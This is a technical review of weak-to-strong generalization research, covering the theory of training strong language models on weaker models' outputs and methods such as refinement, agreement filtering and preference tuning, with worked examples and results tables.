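The theory that Somerstep and colleagues developed alongside their chat-model experiments does include the untouched model. Their strong model has several concepts, or ways of responding, but doesn't identify which one the user wants. In the persona task, one concept would be answering as a pirate and another answering as an ordinary assistant. The weak model has a distorted version of the right concept, as when Falcon answered in good pirate style but named the wrong actor.

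To make this precise, the theory replaces text with numbers. A question is a list of numbers x, each between −1 and 1, and an answer is a single number. The other symbols are:

- **βₖ** is the vector for concept k. A model using that concept answers βₖ·x, plus random noise. Concept 1 is the right one. The vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another (orthonormal).
- **αₖ** is the probability that the strong model uses concept k. Its average answer before training is m·x, where m = Σₖ αₖβₖ.
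- **v** is the weak model's vector. Its similarity to the right concept is r = v·β₁, which lies between 0 and 1, and it is at right angles to all the other concepts.

Training looks for the vector b that best fits the weak model's answers, with a penalty η‖b − m‖² for moving away from the starting model. The penalty stands in for the fact that fine-tuning is usually brief and often changes only some of the weights. (The definition printed in the paper subtracts the penalty, but the proof adds it, which is what the method requires.) On average, the result is a weighted mix of the two models:

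b = g v + (1 − g) m, where g = 1 / (1 + η).

At g = 0 training has changed nothing, and at g = 1 the student copies the weak model. Proposition 3.2 in the paper gives a lower bound on the trained student's expected error:

error ≥ g²‖v − β₁‖² + (1 − g)²‖m − β₁‖² + g(1 − g)(1 − α₁)(1 − r).

The first term comes from the weak model's squared bias, ‖v − β₁‖², and the second from the strong model's squared bias before it is trained on the weak outputs, ‖m − β₁‖². The third arises because the two biases partly point in the same direction.

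The proof is short. Expected squared error is squared bias plus variance, so it can't be less than the squared bias. The student's bias is g(v − β₁) + (1 − g)(m − β₁). Squaring it gives the first two terms and a cross term, 2g(1 − g)(v − β₁)·(m − β₁). Since v and β₁ are at right angles to the other concepts, the dot product is

(v − β₁)·(m − β₁) = α₁r − r − α₁ + 1 = (1 − α₁)(1 − r).

This is never negative. The exact cross term is therefore twice the one in the proposition, which remains true as a lower bound. The proof measures error as a squared distance between vectors. With inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the squared prediction error is a third of that squared distance, so both measures rank models the same way.

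None of the three terms shrinks as the number of weak answers grows, so more data from the same supervisor doesn't help. The paper also considers a noisy supervisor, which has the right vector but adds extra random error to each answer. Without the penalty, a student trained on enough of these answers converges on the right vector, though it needs more of them than it would need correct answers. This is the averaging-out described above, which fails when the supervisor's errors are systematic.

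*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* extends the analysis beyond linear functions and lets training adjust both the concepts and their weights. Some error still remains, no matter how much weak data the student is trained on. But the paper also describes an idealised procedure that recovers the right answers from the same weak data and the strong model's own outputs. It uses deconvolution (undoing a known kind of blurring), and the researchers warn that it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematics. In this theory, the weak answers contain enough information, and the remaining error comes from how training uses them.

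### The same supervisor with two different students

Suppose the strong model has two concepts and puts a weight of 0.8 on the right one. The weak model's vector has length 1 and a similarity of 0.7 to the right concept. The untouched strong model's squared bias is

(0.8 − 1)² + 0.2² = 0.08,

and the weak model's is 2 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.60. After training with weight g on the weak outputs, the student's squared bias, with the full cross term, is

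0.60g² + 0.08(1 − g)² + 0.12g(1 − g) = 0.08 − 0.04g + 0.56g².

This exceeds 0.08 once g is above 0.04 / 0.56, or about 0.07. Even the best choice of g, about 0.04, lowers the squared bias by less than 1%.

If the strong model divides its weight equally among five concepts and the supervisor stays the same, the untouched model's squared bias is 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.80, which is higher than the supervisor's. The student's squared bias becomes 0.80 − 1.12g + 0.92g².

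| Weight on the weak outputs (g) | Two concepts, 0.8 on the right one | Five concepts, 0.2 on each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untouched) | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 1 (copies the supervisor) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With five concepts, full training reduces the squared bias, and stopping at about g = 0.6 reduces it further, to 0.46. The student stopped there is also better than its supervisor. With two concepts, a student at g = 0.5 is better than its supervisor too, but its squared bias is 2.5 times what it was before training. By PGR this would still be a success, because the student has closed two-thirds of the gap between its supervisor and a perfect model.

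As g goes from 0 to 1, training on weak answers reduces the part of the two-concept student's answers that comes from the wrong concept from 0.2 to 0, but raises the part that comes from the weak model's distortion from 0 to 0.71. In the pirate task, this corresponds to losing the assistant's tone and gaining Falcon's mistakes. When Somerstep and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on a mixture of weak answers and the strong model's own, it kept more of its accuracy but learned less of the style, as expected with a lower g.

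A strong model that is already close to right can gain little from training on weak outputs, but it can get much worse. With two concepts, any amount of training is harmful if 1 − r is at least 2(1 − α₁). If the strong model puts α₁ = 0.8 on the right concept, a supervisor with a similarity r of 0.6 or less can only do harm. If it puts 0.95 on the right concept, even a supervisor with a similarity of 0.9 can only do harm.

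In the same theoretical model, each example in a few-shot prompt multiplies a concept's weight by how likely the example is under that concept. Suppose the prompt in the five-concept case contains four weak answers, each twice as likely under the right concept as under any of the others. The right concept's weight grows 16-fold relative to each of the other four, so it becomes 16/20, or 0.8, and the others fall to 0.05 each. The squared bias drops from 0.80 to 0.05, far below the 0.46 achieved with the best amount of training. Prompting changes which concept the strong model uses without distorting the concept itself. The paper's later theorem on rewriting weak answers relies on the same effect.

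Llama2-70b's scores on GSM8K follow the same order. They are lowest zero-shot, higher after fine-tuning on Gemma-2b's solutions, and highest with four of those solutions in the prompt. If weak examples mainly identify the right concept, the theory also explains why it hardly mattered who wrote them. Chat models answering mathematics questions are more like the two-concept model, since they already respond as the test requires.

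The agreement is only qualitative. Nobody can say what value of g corresponds to 1,750 updates with LoRA. The theory also assumes that the strong model's right concept is perfect, whereas the prompted Llama2-70b still failed on over 40% of GSM8K. The assumption about angles matters too, because it ensures that the two models' biases never cancel out. If the weak vector in the two-concept example had a similarity of −0.5 to the wrong concept instead of 0, training would help until g reached about 0.32. A weak model whose mistakes are opposite to the strong model's could be a useful supervisor, even if it is much worse overall.

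### The misfit theorem

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves a more encouraging result about training on weak labels, but it compares the student with its supervisor. In this theory, each model turns its input into features learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning only chooses a function that predicts a number from those features. The functions available to the student must form a convex set, meaning any weighted average of two of them is also available. Linear functions meet this condition, so the theory covers the common practice of training only a network's last layer.

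For any two functions f and h, let d(f, h) be the average of (f(x) − h(x))² over the data. Write s for the trained student, w for the weak supervisor and t for the true function. The theorem is

d(s, t) ≤ d(w, t) − d(s, w).

The last term is the misfit, the student's remaining disagreement with the weak labels after training. The student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least this amount. So the student's advantage comes from the labels it fails to fit, as in the classification example with 30% of the labels wrong.

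The proof is geometric. The student s is the point in the convex set closest to w, and the theorem assumes that t is also in the set. A small step from s towards t stays inside the set, so it can't bring the student closer to w. The angle at s between w and t is therefore at least a right angle, and Pythagoras's theorem becomes an inequality: d(w, t) ≥ d(s, w) + d(s, t). A second theorem adds some error terms to allow for limited data and for a strong model that can't express the true function exactly. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain over the supervisor was very close to the misfit. In 2025, Yao and colleagues extended the result from squared error to a form of KL divergence, with an added assumption about the models' confidence.

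The inequality doesn't include the student's starting point, so the theorem can't determine whether training was better than prompting. In the two-concept example, suppose the student can express only combinations of β₁ and β₂, and the weak vector is 0.7β₁ plus a distortion in a direction the student cannot represent. The student's best fit is 0.7β₁, with an error of 0.3² = 0.09 and a misfit of 0.51. The theorem holds exactly, since 0.60 − 0.51 = 0.09, and the student has 85% less error than its supervisor. But the student's error before training was 0.08, so training made it slightly worse. With five concepts, the same fit would reduce the error from 0.80 to 0.09.

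The two theories differ mainly in what the student can represent. In Proposition 3.2 it can represent any vector, including the weak model's distortion, so full training makes it fit the supervisor exactly and do no better. A more constrained student would do better. If it could only adjust the weights of its two concepts, which have to add up to 1, its best fit would be 0.85β₁ + 0.15β₂, with an error of 0.045, lower than that of both the supervisor and the untrained student. Somerstep and colleagues prove a general version of this result: an ideal learner confined to mixtures of the strong model's own concepts can remove most of the weak model's error.

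A model that writes out solutions is probably closer to the unrestricted case, since even with LoRA, Llama2-70b ended up close to Gemma-2b's score on GSM8K. A classifier with a new layer on fixed features is closer to the case the misfit theorem describes. The theorem's assumptions would therefore be easier to defend for many yes-or-no tasks than for worked solutions, even before considering the choice of baseline.

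### Pretraining and overfitting in later theories

Some later papers analyse how the student's weights change during training, so their theory includes the student's starting point. But the student doesn't always start as a capable model. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), it starts from random weights and learns class labels from the weak model. Before training, it has no ability that a prompt could bring out, so the theory can't be used to compare fine-tuning with prompting.

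Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use a student that begins with a rough idea of the target. The target is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and pretraining gives the student a starting direction somewhere near it. After T updates, the student's expected squared distance from the target is at most

qᵀD₀ + (1 − qᵀ)D∞,

plus a term that vanishes in high dimensions, where qᵀ means q to the power T and q is slightly below 1. D₀ is the largest starting distance that the theorem allows. D∞ is a floor that depends on the learning rate and on the weak supervisor's bias. As training goes on, the bound moves from D₀ towards D∞.

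This guarantees improvement only if D∞ is lower than D₀, which the theorem assumes through its conditions on the supervisor's bias and the learning rate. If a strong model starts much closer to the target than the floor is, as a well-prompted model might, the guarantee no longer holds. The formula is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that such a model gets worse, but it allows a loss as large as the ones on GSM8K. The theorem also covers only students that start very near the target, within about 0.6 to 6.1 degrees for the three nonlinear functions that the researchers worked out. In their simulations, training also worked from up to about 50 degrees away.

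In their longer simulations, students with a good starting direction quickly became better than the supervisor and then overfitted, with their error slowly rising back towards the supervisor's level over the rest of the 2,000 updates. The five-concept student in the table follows a similar path, improving until g is about 0.6 and then returning to 0.60. Stopping early helps such a student keep its gain, but it would help the two-concept student only if training stopped almost at once.

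The team also tested partly pretrained language models on reward modelling, using 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, with smaller models from the same families as supervisors. The earliest versions, such as the first 15 of Pythia, did worse than the supervisor, and later ones did better before levelling off. This is strong evidence that the student's pretraining matters, but it doesn't show whether weak training beats prompting. The researchers trained a new output layer on fixed features and compared the result with the supervisor's accuracy, and such a layer has no useful score before training. They leave mathematical reasoning and code generation to future work.

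*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) shows, by contrast, that a student can learn from a weak model without forgetting its other tasks. The student is a small neural network that predicts a reward, which is the sum of several separate tasks. Pretraining has roughly located each task's key feature within a small subspace of the input, but has not found the feature's exact direction. A weak model that specialises in one task then supervises the student. The paper proves that the number of examples the student needs to learn that task's direction depends on the size of the subspace, not of the whole input. It also proves that the student keeps its features for the other tasks if enough of its neurons are devoted to them.

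Like the five-concept model, their student has much to learn about the target task, and its supervisor is already accurate. The theorem requires the weak model's error to be small, and it can't guarantee the student more precision than that error allows. A supervisor as inaccurate as Gemma-2b was on GSM8K is far from meeting this requirement.

The paper also proves that standard fine-tuning can destroy features of other tasks that resemble the target's, even when the teacher is the true reward function. The standard student trains on inputs from every direction. The weak-to-strong student avoids the damage because it trains almost entirely on inputs from the target task's subspace, and because the method transforms the weak model's scores before using them. This protection wouldn't automatically carry over to naive fine-tuning on text written by a weak model.

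## Training methods that use weak outputs without lowering the student

Naive fine-tuning rewards the student for reproducing its supervisor's answers, including the mistakes. Several methods keep the weak supervisor but stop the student from imitating all its text. Each removes one suspected cause of the drop in performance, so its results are evidence about that cause. The methods don't all beat the same baseline. A method can beat naive fine-tuning on GSM8K by a wide margin and still do no better than prompting the student with four examples written by the weak model.

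### Rewriting the weak answers

If the wording and errors of weak text do the harm, the strong model can write the training text itself and use the weak answers only as a guide. Somerstep and colleagues call this refinement. Their basic version has four steps:

1. Pick a few of the weak model's questions and answers as examples. The team used five for the pirate persona, three for GSM8K and two for MATH.
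2. Put them in a prompt, followed by a different training question without its weak answer.
3. Have the strong model, before any fine-tuning, answer that question.
4. Repeat this for the remaining questions, then fine-tune the strong model on the new answers.

The strong model answers each question from scratch rather than correcting a weak answer. The examples only show it what kind of answer to give.

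Theorem 4.3 in the paper bounds the error of a student trained this way. In the earlier notation, αₖ is the strong model's initial weight on concept k, concept 1 is the right one, and r is the weak model's similarity to it. Let n be the number of rewritten answers, m the number of examples in the prompt, d the length of the list x, and σ² the variance of the noise in the answers. Up to a constant factor, the expected error is at most

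dσ²/n + Σₖ≠₁ (αₖ/α₁) e^(−ρm), where ρ = r²/(36σ²).

The term dσ²/n is the usual error from learning with limited data. The sum bounds the weight that the prompted model still puts on wrong concepts. Both shrink towards zero as n and m grow, whereas by Proposition 3.2 a naively trained student keeps an error that no amount of weak data removes. A worse supervisor only increases the number of examples needed to identify the right concept. If r falls from 0.7 to 0.35, reaching the same bound takes four times as many examples.

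This guarantee holds only if the strong model has a perfect version of the right concept and treats the examples as independent evidence. If its concept is flawed, the rewritten answers have the same flaw. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, a later paper by the same team, reports that idealised deconvolution recovers the right answers but refinement does not.

The theorem also suggests comparing the student with the strong model's few-shot baseline. The rewritten answers are samples from the strong model under a few-shot prompt, so a student that fits them perfectly behaves like that baseline. Refinement therefore mainly moves the effect of a prompt into the weights. Consistent with this, training Llama2-70b on all its own few-shot solutions to GSM8K left it within about 2 points of its few-shot score. The student no longer needs examples in its prompt,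 which is useful but is not a gain in accuracy.

### Two alternatives tested on the pirate persona

Somerstep and colleagues compared refinement with two other methods that Burns and colleagues had proposed to limit the damage from weak labels. In bootstrapping, a weak model is used to train an intermediate model, which is then used to train the strong one. Somerstep and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on the weak answers, then trained GPT-4o-mini on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers.

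The other was the loss term that reinforces a student's confidence in its own predictions. The team couldn't add a term to OpenAI's private training procedure, so as a substitute they included each question twice in the training data, once with the weak model's answer and once with the strong model's own.

The table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores on the 100-question TruthfulQA test, from 1 to 10. The averages cover all four supervisors.

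| Training method | Content, Llama-2 as supervisor | Style, Llama-2 as supervisor | Average content | Average style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.33 | 7.99 | 7.26 | 7.31 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.79 | 8.42 | 3.77 | 7.31 |
| Stand-in for the confidence loss | 7.92 | 2.38 | 6.92 | 3.79 |

Refinement and bootstrapping taught the style equally well on average, but the bootstrapped student's content score was about half that of the student trained by refinement. So a student can learn the style without that loss of content. Bootstrapping probably fails because GPT-3.5-Turbo picks up the weak models' faults and passes them on, much as Llama2-70b passed on whatever was harmful in Gemma-2b's solutions.

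The stand-in kept the content but taught little of the style, which is unsurprising because half its training answers were in the assistant's ordinary voice. It is also a rough substitute for the confidence loss, which acts most where the student and the label conflict, while the doubled data applies equally to every question.

On AlpacaEval, students trained with refinement still scored higher on content than those trained with bootstrapping (8.17 to 5.24), but lower on style (5.70 to 6.98). To improve style, another version of refinement has the strong model summarize the style of a batch of weak answers in one sentence, then answer the training questions with that sentence as an instruction. Students trained on these answers improved in style as well. The team didn't test the simpler baseline of putting the sentence in the original model's system prompt.

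### Repairing the false biographies

Refinement from examples backfired on the biographies with deliberate errors. Somerstep and colleagues report that when they asked the strong model to infer the values behind these texts, which misstated women's achievements, it picked up harmful values. They therefore showed the model each false biography along with the request that the biography answered, and told it only to improve the answer.

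Training on the improved texts left accuracy about the same as the zero-shot baseline. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score went from 8.97 to 9.03 and GPT-4o-mini's from 8.76 to 8.77, whereas naive fine-tuning had lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points. Representation improved, with the share of stories about women rising from 71% to 96% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 92% to 98% for GPT-4o-mini.

The repair left some errors in place. In one improved text, Judith Love Cohen is an aerospace engineer again, but she still saves the crew of *Arctic Explorer 13*, a ship invented in the false version. Average accuracy didn't fall, so a student can apparently learn from otherwise sound text that contains some errors.

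The theory also suggests why refinement improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance in mathematics but did little for GPT-4o-mini's. If a chat model already answers in roughly the right way, a few weak examples give it little new information, and the rewritten solutions resemble what it would have written anyway.

### Keeping the questions on which both models agree

Refinement replaces the weak model's text but leaves the strong model's wrong answers in the training data. Yang and colleagues tried to remove these wrong answers without an answer key by keeping only the questions on which the weak model and the prompted Llama2-70b reached the same final answer.

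Agreement between the weak and strong models is evidence that an answer is correct when a question has many possible wrong answers. Suppose the weak model is right on 25% of questions and the strong model on 56%, independently. Both are right on 14% of questions and both are wrong on 33%. If two wrong answers match one time in twenty, wrong agreements make up 1.65% of questions, so about 89% of the agreed answers are correct. In a yes-or-no task, two wrong answers always match, so filtering by agreement would be much less useful.

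The measured accuracy of the agreed answers on GSM8K was close to this, at 88% with Gemma-2b as supervisor. On MATH with Llama2-7b, it was only 46%, because the two models were rarely both right. Agreement also favours easy questions, since a weak model has to be able to solve them.

The next table shows how many points the agreement filter and a perfect answer key each added on GSM8K when Llama2-70b trained on its own solutions.

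| Supervisor | Gain from the agreement filter | Gain from the answer key | Share of the answer key's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 0.60 | 5.25 | 11% |
| Llama2-7b | 2.57 | 5.15 | 50% |
| Mistral-7b | 3.11 | 4.32 | 72% |

Agreement with a better supervisor was a better substitute for the key. With Gemma-2b the gain was only eight questions, which could be chance.

A second round of filtering and training brought the student supervised by Gemma-2b to 60.12%, which is 31 points above naive fine-tuning but less than 4 above the few-shot baseline. The team also repeated the first round with carefully chosen examples that had raised the few-shot score to 64.06%. The trained student reached 64.75%, or nine more correct answers than few-shot prompting with the same examples. Better examples in the prompt therefore helped more than this training did.

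Yang and colleagues also trained students on both models' solutions to the agreed questions. After two rounds with Gemma-2b, this mixed student scored 56.03%, no better than prompting. But given ten attempts at each question, it answered 85% of the questions correctly at least once, compared with 80% for the student trained only on Llama2-70b's text.

The weak text seems to have added variety. In the Llama2-7b experiment, the student trained on its own text wrote nearly the same solution all ten times on more than 36% of questions. A model that can produce both right and wrong solutions is more useful for the next stage than one that keeps repeating the same solution.

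### Weak solutions as one side of a comparison

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of preference tuning, compares the model's probabilities p with those of its starting point p₀. For a question x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it lowers

−log s(λ [log p(y⁺ | x)/p₀(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)/p₀(y⁻ | x)]),

where s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and λ is a positive constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. If both answers share a habit, such as very short working, making that habit more likely raises both terms and roughly cancels out. Supervised fine-tuning has nothing to cancel it.

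Yang and colleagues built their pairs from the mixed student and the original weak solutions:

1. The student writes ten solutions to each training question.
2. If at least six share a final answer, that answer counts as correct. Otherwise the question is dropped.
3. If the weak solution has the same answer, it becomes the preferred text, paired with one of the student's dissenting solutions.
4. If it has a different answer, it becomes the rejected text, paired with one of the student's majority solutions.

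In the roommates problem, the weak solution that misses the word "twice" is now the rejected text, so the student learns from it not to leave out the doubling.

The team trained with DPO and a variant called ORPO. The last column compares ORPO with the few-shot baseline, which used four examples from the supervisor in that row.

| Problems | Supervisor | Few-shot baseline | Mixed student | After DPO | After ORPO | ORPO's gain over prompting |
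|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama2-7b | 59.06 | 62.62 | 66.19 | 68.16 | +9.10 points |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2b | 56.48 | 56.03 | 64.52 | 63.91 | +7.43 points |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7b | 61.56 | 68.39 | 70.96 | 72.18 | +10.62 points |
| MATH | Llama2-7b | 11.40 | 14.00 | 12.00 | 15.00 | +3.60 points |
| MATH | Gemma-2b | 12.60 | 14.20 | 11.60 | 16.00 | +3.40 points |
| MATH | Mistral-7b | 11.80 | 14.80 | 13.40 | 17.00 | +5.20 points |

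All six students beat their prompted baselines when trained with ORPO, including the five that fell below them when trained naively. The gains on GSM8K are about four standard errors or more, but the three on MATH are only 1.5 to 2.4 standard errors each.

DPO lowered every MATH score, and the student supervised by Gemma-2b finished below the few-shot baseline. Yang and colleagues cite other work that attributes such drops to DPO's lack of regularisation. Whether preference tuning helps or harms the student can therefore depend on the choice of loss function.

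With Gemma-2b, DPO's 64.52% is only six questions better than the best prompt, which reached 64.06% with chosen examples. But the DPO student started from the randomly drawn examples, and the team didn't run the second stage from the chosen ones, so it is unclear whether the two improvements would add up.

One ablation shows that the weak model's solutions contributed to the improvement. With Llama2-7b as supervisor, DPO on pairs in which Llama2-70b had written both solutions left the score almost unchanged, at 62.40%, compared with 66.19% when every pair included a weak solution. Pairs from one model mostly contrast its common answers with its rare ones, so they add little information that its answers don't already reflect.

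On OlympicArena, where Llama3-8b-instruct had outscored the prompted Llama3-70b, filtering for agreement kept 746 of the 6,020 questions. Llama3-70b scored 12.78% after training on Llama3-8b-instruct's solutions to these questions and 9.58% after training on its own. On GSM8K with Gemma-2b, the student did better with its own solutions. Both results are what one would expect if the model that currently answers better also writes the better training text.

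After preference tuning, the student answered 49 of 313 questions correctly (15.65%), compared with 27 for few-shot prompting and 39 for naive fine-tuning. Its lead is 2.7 standard errors over prompting but only about one over naive fine-tuning, so this result is stronger evidence that the method beats prompting than that it beats naive fine-tuning.

### Preference pairs from two weak models

Yang's pairs still depend on a strong model that can judge which answer is probably right. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, where they propose that a student can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if both are worse than its own.

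In their first test, they took UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, and removed answers from models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest, either to imitate the preferred answers or to prefer them with DPO. In a second test, each pair combined one of the student's own answers with one from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following.

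| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | |
| Imitate the weak models' preferred answers | 56.1 | −7.8 |
| Prefer those answers to still weaker ones | 64.5 | +0.6 |
| Imitate its own answers | 62.7 | −1.2 |
| Prefer its own answers to the 3B model's | 64.3 | +0.4 |
| Prefer the 3B model's answers to its own | 63.2 | −0.7 |

Training the student on the weak answers as targets lowered its score by almost 8 points, but using the same answers as one half of a comparison did not lower it. This fits the earlier results for Qwen3-8B and Tülu3-8B. The gains are small enough that they could be variation between training runs, but this is less likely because reversing the pairs lowered the score.

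An artificial task shows the effect more clearly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the number barely changed. The student had learned to add headings but not how many to use. Preference training for a real quality such as thoroughness could overshoot in the same way.

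Geng and colleagues then tried the method at full scale on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Two small models from one family answered the same set of about 271,000 prompts. The larger model's answer always counted as better, so the method needed no correct answers or human ratings. GPT-4o's judgments matched this rule for 80.5% of the pairs in the best-performing dataset.

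The student initially averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training it on preference pairs from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct raised its average to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which used answers from much larger models and judgments from GPT-4o, gave 63.0. Pairs from the 3B and 1B Llama models gave 61.1. Pairs from Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct and a 0.5B model gave 59.3, even though the 1.5B model itself averaged only 45.8.

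"Weak" here refers to a model's average score, though. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct scored 63.1 on MATH, about twice the student's 31.2. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a lower average than the student but beat it on four of the 11 benchmarks. The student gained an average of 8.4 points on those four but only 1.3 on the other seven, and its score fell on two of the seven. Much of the improvement may therefore be ordinary learning from a better model. GSM8K is the strongest single piece of evidence against that explanation, because the student rose from 76.0 to 81.5 although the Llama supervisor scored 75.7.

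Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, the student's gains grew with the quality gap between the paired answers, as rated by GPT-4o, until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. But training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. The training had made the student less likely to produce either answer in a pair, which the researchers suspect is harmful when both are much better than the student's own.

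### Why a difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for a simple yes-or-no classifier. The correct label for an input x depends on which side of a plane x lies on, and t is a unit vector perpendicular to that plane. The two weak models have unit vectors c and r, with c closer to t. Their labels y_c and y_r are 0 or 1.

If the student gives probability q to label 1, fitting y_c alone changes its vector in the direction (y_c − q)x. Subtracting the corresponding change for the rejected label gives

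(y_c − q)x − (y_r − q)x = (y_c − y_r)x.

The student's own prediction no longer appears in the expression. Averaged over inputs from a standard normal distribution, the expression is proportional to c − r. Its component along the truth is c·t − r·t, which is positive whenever c is the better model, even if both models are worse than guessing (for example, c·t = −0.1 and r·t = −0.4).

The difference also contains both weak models' errors. In high dimensions, these are usually almost at right angles to the student's errors, so a little training helps the student more than it harms it. The theorem requires that the useful part of the difference outweigh any overlap between the weak models' errors and the student's, and that training stop early enough.

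The possible gain can be small when the student is already capable and the difference c − r is noisy. For example, if a student has a similarity of 0.8 to the truth, the weak models have similarities of 0.5 and 0.2, and all their errors are at right angles to each other, their accuracies are 79.5%, 66.7% and 56.4%. Moving the student along c − r raises its accuracy to 79.7% at best, and moving it about twice that far returns it to 79.5%. This limit may explain why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by only 0.6 points.

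### Weak solutions checked against correct answers

Some of the most encouraging results from training on weaker models' reasoning depend on an answer key, which lets researchers discard wrong solutions to the questions the student trains on. A key provides more help than correct answers used earlier to train the supervisor. Those earlier answers stand in for the expertise a human overseer would already have.

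Bansal and colleagues trained Gemma2-27B on solutions by Gemma2-9B, using an answer key to select the correct ones. The smaller model made three attempts for each one by the larger model. If the smaller model solves a problem 30% of the time, at least one of its three attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, whereas a larger model that succeeds 40% of the time gets only one attempt. Without the key, the same proportion of solutions would be wrong however many attempts the smaller model made.

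On MATH, the 9B model solved 11% more problems with three attempts than the 27B model did with one, and 6% more with 30 attempts than the 27B model did with ten. It also produced 86% and 125% more distinct correct solutions per problem in these two comparisons. This variety probably explains why the 9B model's filtered solutions were better training data. The advantage also held on Functional MATH, a set of variants of the original problems.

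These comparisons between training sets show that filtered weak text can beat the student's own text at equal cost, but they don't show how much training on either improves on prompting the student.

The main result of Yuan and colleagues also depends on an answer check. Their results with every solution kept are closer to true weak supervision, and these include both gains and losses against the zero-shot baseline.

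## How published studies choose their baselines

Whether a student looks successful can depend on which score researchers compare it with. Burns and colleagues compared their main results with the weak floor and the strong ceiling. They also ran a smaller prompting experiment, which later discussions sometimes overlook.

### Prompting in the original study

Burns and colleagues tested whether performance gap recovered (PGR) was high simply because large pretrained models could already solve the tasks from a simple prompt, in which case the weak labels would have contributed little. They prompted models of many sizes on seven of their 22 language tasks, with a prompt written for each task.

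"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" first compares zero-shot prompting, five-shot prompting with correct labels, and fine-tuning on correct labels. Both kinds of prompting did poorly at most model sizes but improved sharply for the largest models, where five-shot prompting did about as well as fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

They then put the weak supervisor's labels in the five-shot prompt. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels, but it was higher with better supervisors. On GSM8K, by contrast, the choice of weak model to write the examples made little difference to Llama2-70b's accuracy.

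On yes-or-no tasks, naive fine-tuning on weak labels beat a prompt with five weak labels when the student was small. But even on these tasks, the prompt did as well or better with the largest students, though fine-tuning with the extra confidence loss still generally beat it. The plotted results are averages over the seven tasks, so a difference near zero could combine gains on some tasks with losses on others.

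Somerstep and colleagues write that the OpenAI study compared the trained student with its supervisor but not with the strong model before fine-tuning. This is incorrect for these seven tasks, but it fairly describes the headline results, because PGR does not include the prompted score and the prompting experiment did not cover chess, reward modelling or the other 15 language tasks.

### What should count as success

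Somerstep and colleagues require the student to beat a version of the strong model that had no weak supervision. Read literally, this criterion makes the baseline zero-shot, because a prompt with examples written by the weak model contains weak supervision.

A base model can pass that test too easily. Llama2-70b passed it on GSM8K after training on Gemma-2b's solutions, but it did far better when given four of those solutions in a prompt instead.

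PGR instead tests whether flawed supervision limits a student to its supervisor's level. This matters if future models have abilities that no prompt can bring out, which Burns and colleagues suspect could happen. Today's models have trained on a lot of human text about most test subjects, and a prompt probably works best when it resembles text from training. A future model might acquire some abilities through reinforcement learning, without training on any text that contains examples of them.

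An experiment with images shows that weak labels can work where prompting is impossible. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images. The pretrained models could not take written instructions, but after training on AlexNet's labels they did much better than AlexNet. Somerstep's criterion is of little use here, because the models could not name any class before this training and so had no meaningful score to beat.

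This is a good reason not to treat a prompted score as the limit of what a model can do, but a weaker reason to leave the score out of a study of written mathematics or chat, where researchers can easily prompt the model and the prompt often works well.

### When prompting brings out too little

Prompting can also fail on ordinary language tasks. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested whether base Llama 3.1 models could judge if a solution to a GSM8K problem is correct, if an answer to a TruthfulQA question is true, and which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. Zero-shot accuracy was often no better than guessing, even with a highly optimised prompt that Anthropic had developed for its own base models.

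The same models could do much better without any outside labels. In the team's method, internal coherence maximisation, the base model labels the training questions itself and searches for a set of labels that fit together. The method scores a set by

U = a Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I,

where p is the base model's probability for label yᵢ, a is a constant, and I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both marked correct. The search has four steps:

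1. Give eight questions random labels.
2. Pick another question, or one that already has a label, and assign the label that the model finds most likely given all the others.
3. Repair any contradictions that the new label causes.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. Otherwise keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had chosen. It scored 77.0% on GSM8K solutions, compared with 78.1% after training on correct labels, and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 92.0%. On the chatbot replies, it scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% after training on human annotators' labels.

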